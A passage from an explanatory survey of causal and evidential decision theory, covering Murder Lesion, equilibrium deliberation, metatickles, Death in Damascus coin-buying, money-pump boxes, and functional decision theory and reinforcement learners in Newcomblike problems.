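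If c is your credence that you have the lesion, then U(shoot) = 10 − 40c. Your initial credence is 0.2, so U(shoot) = 2, and Egan concludes that under CDT you must shoot. Joyce replies that Egan conflates evaluating an act with being ready to choose it. Joyce holds that you should always evaluate acts by their causal expected utility, using your current credences (Current Evaluation). But you should act on that evaluation only if your credences reflect all the freely available evidence that is relevant to what your acts are likely to cause (Full Information). A blackjack player who hasn't yet looked at her face-down card can still work out the odds of taking another card, but it would be foolish to act on them when she is free to look at the card first.

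The result of your own calculation is evidence you have not yet used. You start out 24% confident that you will shoot. Finding that shooting looks better, and believing you are free to do what looks better, makes you more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. The calculation stops giving you new evidence only when c, your credence that you have the lesion, reaches 0.25, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0. If your credences in the lesion given each act stay fixed, your credence that you will shoot is then 9/28, or about 0.32. Joyce concludes that you may shoot, refrain or toss a coin to decide.

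He also considers the case where you learn nothing about the lesion from the calculation, perhaps because a chance device in your brain produces it 20% of the time at the moment of choice. Then c stays at 0.2 and you should shoot. Joyce thinks this is plainly right, since you are accepting a bet with an 80% chance of winning 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30. He argues that Egan has no counterexample in either case.

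### Should you avoid a choice you know you will regret?

At Joyce's equilibrium, you know that you will regret whichever act you choose. If you decide to shoot, U(shoot) falls to −16.7, and if you decide to refrain, it rises to 7.9. Joyce distinguishes two principles that might seem to forbid choosing either act. No Regrets-I forbids an act if you know that you will later be better informed and prefer something else. Joyce reads Piaf's maxim this way and rejects it. No Regrets-II forbids an act only if it looks worse now than some alternative when you average your later evaluations over what you might learn.

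No Regrets-II explains why regret usually matters. If an expert tells you that you will bitterly regret eating a certain chilli pepper, you learn something about the pepper that immediately makes eating it less attractive. The principle forbids neither act in Murder Lesion. At equilibrium you assign probability 9/28 to deciding to shoot and 19/28 to refraining. The average of −16.7 and 7.9, weighted by these probabilities, is 0, so shooting and refraining are both worth 0. This calculation already includes your possible regrets, and Joyce says that a further penalty would count them twice.

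Joyce adds that a regret can be unwarranted. You would be right to regret shooting only if you had the lesion, which is 25% likely, and you would then be 30 worse off than if you had refrained. You would be right to regret refraining only if you lacked the lesion, which is 75% likely, and you would then be 10 worse off than if you had shot. The expected loss is therefore 7.5 for either act. This seems a good answer to Arntzenius. His example of the advising friend doesn't help his case either, because a friend who knew what you were going to do would always recommend the other act.

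Many people will still feel that shooting is plainly wrong. Joyce responds that strong, stable intuitions about choices can be mistaken, as decades of psychological research have shown. For example, people give too much weight to losses measured from the status quo, and refraining looks like the status quo here. He suggests redescribing the case so that Alfred is about to murder ten people, which is worth −10. Killing him would prevent this, but if you shoot and miss, he will murder them and also make life terrible for everyone else, which is worth −40. The new description subtracts 10 from every outcome and leaves the decision unchanged, but Joyce expects that some people will now be less comfortable about refraining.

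This shows only that the intuition could be a mistake. Joyce sticks to his view even if shooters almost always have the lesion and non-shooters almost never do. He suggests that people resist it in such cases because they stop seeing the choice as free. Armendt has a simpler explanation. He thinks people start by assuming that Mary, the shooter in Egan's version, prefers to shoot, then infer that she probably has the lesion, and stop there. One more step of reasoning would make shooting look better again.

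Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may explain part of the intuition. In Solomon's version of the psychopath button, pressing is worth −1,000 to a psychopath and 100 to anyone else. A risk-neutral person with a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath values pressing at 45. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory starts from the worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of improving on it. If a person with the same credence squares that chance, pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25. Refraining then remains the better act even when he is sure he will refrain, so the instability disappears.

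The result depends on the numbers. With the same weighting, Joyce's Murder Lesion still ends in a tie, though the equilibrium credence in shooting drops from about 0.32 to 0.13. Causal theorists who accept risk aversion can therefore explain some of the reluctance to shoot, but they cannot always show that shooting is wrong.

### Armendt's case for acting on current credences

Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret but denies that CDT requires anyone to reach equilibrium. On what he calls unadorned CDT, the rational act at any moment is the one with the highest U by the person's current credences. Shooting is therefore rational for Mary while she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, but refraining becomes rational if deliberation convinces her that she has it. Armendt doesn't see this change as a fault in CDT, just as we wouldn't blame an adviser for changing his advice as relevant news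 came in. He makes the same point against Egan's complaint that CDT holds people to their initial views.

Mary might stop deliberating because she has reached equilibrium, is tired or has run out of time. Thinking takes time and effort, and Full Information covers only freely available evidence. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that it can be rational to stop early when continuing would take too much of either. The two therefore disagree only about someone who stops early when she would have lost nothing by continuing.

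Joyce's blackjack example is of limited help with that case, because the player expects, by her current credences, to gain from looking at her card, so CDT already gives her a reason to look. The person aiming at Alfred does not expect to gain from deliberating further. By her initial credences, shooting now is worth 2, while deliberating until the acts tie and then tossing a fair coin is worth 1. If she ought to keep deliberating, it must be because something is wrong with her credences. She thinks that shooting is best and that she is free to do what is best, yet she is only 24% confident that she will shoot. This mismatch gives her a good reason to revise her beliefs. But because this reason is epistemic, as Plommer also takes Joyce's grounds to be, it suggests that Armendt is right to treat Full Information as an addition to CDT.

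Some recent work is closer to Joyce's view. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) holds that a person's impressions before deliberation should not determine her conclusion, and probably will not. Solomon favours continuing to equilibrium if nothing forces a choice and deliberating has no drawbacks, but calls the right response to instability an open problem.

| | Arntzenius | Joyce | Armendt |
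|---|---|---|---|
| What must a rational person reach? | An equilibrium that no other exceeds in utility | Equilibrium, if deliberation is free | No particular state |
| What may she do? | The theory evaluates her final credences, not her acts | Any act that ties for best at equilibrium | Any act with the highest U when she stops |
| What does foreseeable regret show? | She is not fully rational | Nothing beyond its effect on U now | Nothing beyond its effect on U now |

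Armendt points out that all three can accept the same shortcut. Finding the exact equilibrium is hard when the outcomes and probabilities are untidy. But someone who sees that her deliberation is heading for a tie doesn't need the exact credences, because she can "just pick" one of the tied acts. If she has many options, she may first have to rule out those that would not be tied for best.

Picking is harder than it sounds if the agent can still change her mind. Plommer observes that as she starts to carry out her choice, she will become more confident that she will complete it, and the other act will look better. She would have to either keep her equilibrium credences until it was too late to turn back, which is unlikely, or go through with an act she had come to think was worse. Joyce replies that if she can still revoke her decision, she will return to equilibrium, and if she can't, her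 later wish to undo it is no reason against having made it. That answers the charge of irrationality but doesn't explain how the agent gets herself to act.

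## Does equilibrium settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory?

Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt disagree about equilibrium, but all three value acts by U. Someone who values acts by V can also deliberate in Skyrms's way, and some philosophers have hoped that she would then choose as a causal decision theorist does. Whether she does so in Newcomb's problem depends only on the gap, which is her credence that the million is there if she takes one box minus her credence that it is there if she takes both.

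V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

With the earlier credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8, so taking one box is better by 799,000. Taking both boxes would be better if the gap fell below 0.001.

### The metatickle defence

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that the gap disappears for a rational person. Suppose you felt a tickle in your little finger whenever the million was in the box. Once you had checked for the tickle, your choice would give you no further evidence about the box. Eells thought that a rational person's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute for the tickle, a "metatickle". The predictor can forecast her choice only because something influences both the choice and the forecast. If she is rational, it must influence her choice through what she believes and wants. So once she knows what she believes and wants, her choice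 is no further evidence about the box, and V and U agree. Jeffrey similarly held that people act on the credences they have at the end of deliberation, when they already know nearly everything they could learn from their act.

Skyrms tested this idea with a model of deliberation in which the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the chooser becomes certain of either act, and her credence moves towards the act with the higher V. For example, let q be her credence that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.5. If she starts there, taking one box looks far better, so q falls and the gap shrinks. When q is about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the acts tie. If q fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and q would rise again. She therefore remains almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian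 doubts". She would end up certain of taking both only if she had been more than about 99.97% sure of it from the start.

Eells replied in 1984 that a person may also feel an urgency to decide, which drives her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not among her preferences about outcomes, so Eells was proposing a new theory rather than defending EDT. Huttegger instead lets the gap close as deliberation goes on, whatever the value of q. If the gap starts at 0.8 and halves each round, it is 0.0016 after nine rounds, and taking one box still looks better. After ten it is 0.0008, so taking both looks better, and q then rises towards 1. On this view, Skyrms's chooser stops too soon, because when the acts tie but the gap is not yet zero, she still believes that her act would be evidence about what is in the box, and so has reason to go on thinking.

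This works only if thinking can close the gap. She may believe that the predictor knows something about how she chooses that she can't discover by introspection. Huttegger doesn't consider that belief irrational, but says that someone who holds it does not expect to act with "integrity", meaning purely on her credences, utilities and accepted decision rule. David Lewis had objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people with imperfect self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best version of each theory. Even so, the condition is hard to meet with the usual prizes. If the predictor's private knowledge leaves a gap of just 0.002, taking one box is still better by 1,000.

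Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, proves a more general limit. If credences in states conditional on acts change continuously during deliberation, no coherent way of deliberating can make V and U agree in the end from every starting point. In the proof, you are certain that a "nice demon" has correctly predicted your act. Act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 2, but either would pay nothing if the demon had predicted the other. V is therefore 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. But if you end up certain that you will choose act 1, U is 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2.

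The two values of V could change only if your credence in a mistaken prediction rose from zero. A bettor could exploit this by first getting from you, for free, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and later selling it back to you at a positive price. The same argument applies to Huttegger's dynamics if the chooser is certain that the predictor is infallible, since closing the gap would also require raising a credence from zero.

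### The metatickle in Damascus

Unstable problems are harder still for the metatickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's dynamics to a man who loses 1 by travelling, which is the same decision as the earlier version with an incentive to stay. Let a be his credence that the book names Aleppo if he stays, and b his credence that it names Aleppo if he goes. Then:

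V(Damascus) − V(Aleppo) = 10(a + b) − 9

In Newcomb's problem the ranking depends on the difference between two conditional credences, and deliberation removes that difference, but here the ranking depends on their sum. Khan thinks it most plausible that a and b move towards each other at the same speed, because there is no more reason to trust one than the other. In that case their sum stays the same, and so does the ranking. If the book is 90% reliable, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. They meet at 0.5, and the man becomes certain that he will stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, he would have become certain that he would go.

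A causal deliberator in this problem ends with a credence of 7/16 in going. An evidential deliberator who starts elsewhere can end there only if a and b change at different rates and both reach 0.45 just when his credence in going is 7/16. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced. (Khan gives the causal target as 0.474, but with the 99% reliability that Khan assumes, the usual method gives 0.449.) It is also odd that the man who becomes certain that he will stay is only 50% confident that Death will be there. He has stopped believing that the book is reliable, although nothing he has learned about the book supports this.

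According to Joyce, Jeffrey later argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. If they are, causal and evidential decision theory still disagree about some of them, and we can compare how the followers of each theory fare.

### Paying Death's merchant for a coin toss

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) gives the man in Damascus a third option. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will use the coin, but not how it will land. Let the fee be 1, and go back to the symmetric problem, where survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the book is 90% reliable. The coin gives him an even chance of survival whatever the book says:

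U(coin) = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

As before, each city's U is 10 times his credence that the book names the other city. Since these credences add up to 1:

U(Aleppo) + U(Damascus) = 10

At least one city is therefore always worth 5 or more, so the coin is never best. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu sets out Ahmed's proof that the coin is never best at any positive fee. Deliberation can't change this, because it holds whatever credence the man gives to each act. At equilibrium he has a credence of 0.5 in going to each city and none in buying the coin. Yet people who buy the coin average 4, while the rest average 1, because only one in ten of them survives. V is likewise 4 for the coin and 1 for either city, so EDT favours the coin.

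Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until we know how Death makes his predictions, and that once we fill in an explanation, it is no longer clear that buying the coin is right. But the case doesn't require a predictor with fantastic powers. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow describes a choice between two vials, one of them poisoned by a predictor who is right only 60% of the time. People who choose a vial survive 40% of the time, while those who toss a coin survive 50% of the time. It still seems worth paying a small enough fee to toss a coin.

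Joyce gives a different answer in a 2018 chapter in the collection. According to Gallow, Joyce thinks we confuse two decisions. In the first, the man decides whether to buy the coin, and if he declines he will choose a city later. That later choice is a future event that declining would bring about and that is correlated with the book, rather than one of his present options. With the Damascus numbers, declining has a U of 1 and the coin has a U of 4, so a causal decision theorist buys the coin. In the second, he chooses among the coin, Aleppo and Damascus all at once. He should deliberate until the cities tie at 5 and then "pick" one, which for Joyce means selecting one of several equally good acts by a process that doesn't depend on their utilities.

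Gallow, a self-described "lapsed causal decision theorist", finds the defence compelling but can't see why the two decisions should be treated differently. In both, if the man doesn't buy the coin, his reasoning ends and an arational process takes over that usually leads him to Death, though it starts sooner in the second. The resulting advice is that he may pick a city but should avoid putting himself in a position where he will pick one. Joyce's distinction does follow from the definition of U, but it makes whether the man should pay for the coin depend on whether he has to decide about it a moment before he chooses a city, which is hard to accept.

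### Boxes that lose money

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who can profit from this feature of CDT. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her predictions are 75% reliable. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses $0.25 on average.

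A causal decision theorist buys anyway. The seller predicted that he would buy at most one box, so at least one box contains $3. His credences that the first box and the second box contain money must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. That box has a U of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50, while buying nothing is worth 0. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help, because he ends up with a credence of 0.5 in buying each box, and each then has a U of at least 0.50. As in Plommer's game show, the acts look better at equilibrium than the results that agents get by being there.

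Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the example so that the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

One causal reply is that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough, but the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of them, but loses about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people play even rock-paper-scissors in exploitable patterns, and that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

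A buyer with an unpredictable coin could profit by tossing it to choose a box. But he has no causal reason to prefer tossing the coin to buying a box that is tied for best. If the seller can see him toss it and empties the boxes when he does, the buyer has a causal reason not to toss it.

A causal theorist can also reply that refusing to buy can mean missing a profit. If the seller correctly predicts that someone will buy nothing, both boxes contain $3, and he could have made $2 by buying either one. This resembles the causal defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which holds that one-boxers end up richer only because they had better options. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the cases differ because the box buyer could have walked away without losing anything.

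### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius replies to the question "why aren't you rich?" with a case in which evidential decision theorists do worse. Mary must repeatedly bet on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of the games and of her choices tells her whether she will win.

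If Mary hears that she will win her bet, V is 1 for betting on the Yankees and 2 for betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, V is −2 for the Yankees and −1 for the Red Sox. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.7 per game. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist ignores the announcements, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 0.7 per game.

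A footnote adds that this causal bettor has no credences about which bet he will choose. That is a surprising assumption from Arntzenius, who requires a rational person's act credences to be in equilibrium. The example changes if we drop it. Let p be the bettor's credence, after the announcement, that she will bet on the Yankees. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees will win exactly if she bets on them, so her credence that they will win is also p:

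U(Yankees) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

U(Red Sox) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

If she hears that she will lose, her credence that the Yankees will win is 1 − p, so U(Yankees) is 1 − 3p and U(Red Sox) is 3p − 1.

| Announcement | p | U(Yankees) | U(Red Sox) | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You will win | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| You will win | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| You will win | 0 | −2 | 2 | Yes |
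| You will lose | 1 | −2 | 2 | No |
| You will lose | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| You will lose | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |

After she is told "you will win", she can be in equilibrium while certain that she will bet on the Yankees, which has a utility of 1, or while certain that she will bet on the Red Sox, which has a utility of 2. Arntzenius adds the condition that no other equilibrium may have a higher utility, so his theory requires her to bet on the Red Sox, as evidential decision theory does.

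The rider would also make her poor. If she always bets on the Red Sox when she hears that she will win, she can't hear this before a Yankees victory, because the announcement would be false. The Yankees win nine games out of ten, and before each of those games she must hear that she will lose, bet on the Red Sox and lose 1. Even if she wins 2 in each of the remaining games, she loses 0.7 per game on average, just as Mary does.

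Without the rider, deliberation often leads to the policy that pays more. Suppose she is undecided before the announcement and regards her choice as independent of the game. Hearing "you will win" raises her credence that she will bet on the Yankees to 0.9, since most winning bets are on the Yankees. That is above 2/3, so further deliberation takes it to 1. The rider secured the larger prize in the earlier two-door example but has the opposite effect here, so good results can't be its general justification.

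In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance creates no new problems for CDT, and that some supposedly new problems are old ones in another form. The table supports this view. After "you will win", the bettor is in the position of someone facing the nice demon, and after "you will lose", she faces an unstable problem like Death in Damascus.

Arntzenius also imagines a predictor who rewards people for taking only box A even when they can see what is in both boxes. These people end up richer than everyone else, but Arntzenius thinks they are plainly insane. By contrast, Preston Greene defends the corresponding choice in a see-through version of Newcomb's problem, according to Gallow's review.

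### Functional decision theory and machines that learn

Some people who work on AI take the coin and the boxes as reasons to replace CDT. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post on AI researcher Nate Soares's blog, calls CDT "broken" and says that narrow AI systems that reason about causal counterfactuals implicitly use it. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the man who meets an infallible Death the chance to buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he is almost sure he will survive in Aleppo, he will buy it and lose his dollar. He will also buy it in equilibrium, because with a credence of 0.5 that he will survive, he expects a net gain of 0.5 × $11 − $1 = $4.50.

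In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Benjamin Levinstein and Soares argue for functional decision theory. On this theory, a person should choose the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, given that any accurate model of the procedure would have the same output. If Death forecasts the man's choice by modelling how he decides, the man should treat the forecast as depending on his choice. Either city is then worth 1 and the coin 4, so he buys the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this theory among those that recommend refusing both boxes.

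It differs from EDT when an act is correlated with a state but no one has modelled the person's decision. In the earlier example of the habit and the illness, changing how she decides would not change whether she has the underlying condition, so the theory permits her to enjoy the habit.

Schwarz says that an earlier paper on functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, rests on the intuition that the supposedly irrational choices in such cases are really rational. Schwarz still thinks it rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They disagree partly about whether to evaluate an act, given what is already in the boxes, or the procedure that produces it. Someone designing a machine has a practical reason to care about the procedure, since others may be able to inspect it before the machine acts. That doesn't show that the machine's acts are irrational by its own standards.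 Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would be true if a fixed procedure had a different output from its actual one.

Equilibrium also matters for machines that don't reason about their choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions, as well as on the actions themselves. In one example, drivers who know that self-driving cars are cautious may cut them off more often, so being known for careful driving has a disadvantage that a single careful manoeuvre does not.

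Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy settles down, and its estimates are then accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is best given that policy. Otherwise a better action would come to have a higher estimate, and the policy would change.

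In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can settle only on taking both. The theorem describes how these learners behave, and Bell and colleagues say that this behavior is not always desirable.

They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the other effects of actions depend continuously on the policy. As in Skyrms's model, however, the process may never reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the learner's probabilities but not which city the learner will draw, and the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which is also the best policy. A learner that always gives nearly all its probability to the action that currently looks best can't settle on that mixture. In simulations of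 an asymmetric version, learners that spread their probability more smoothly reliably found the ratifiable mixture if they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these smoother learners almost surely never settle. They conjecture that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In their simulations, the learners kept cycling among the three moves, as deliberation can cycle among the three doors.
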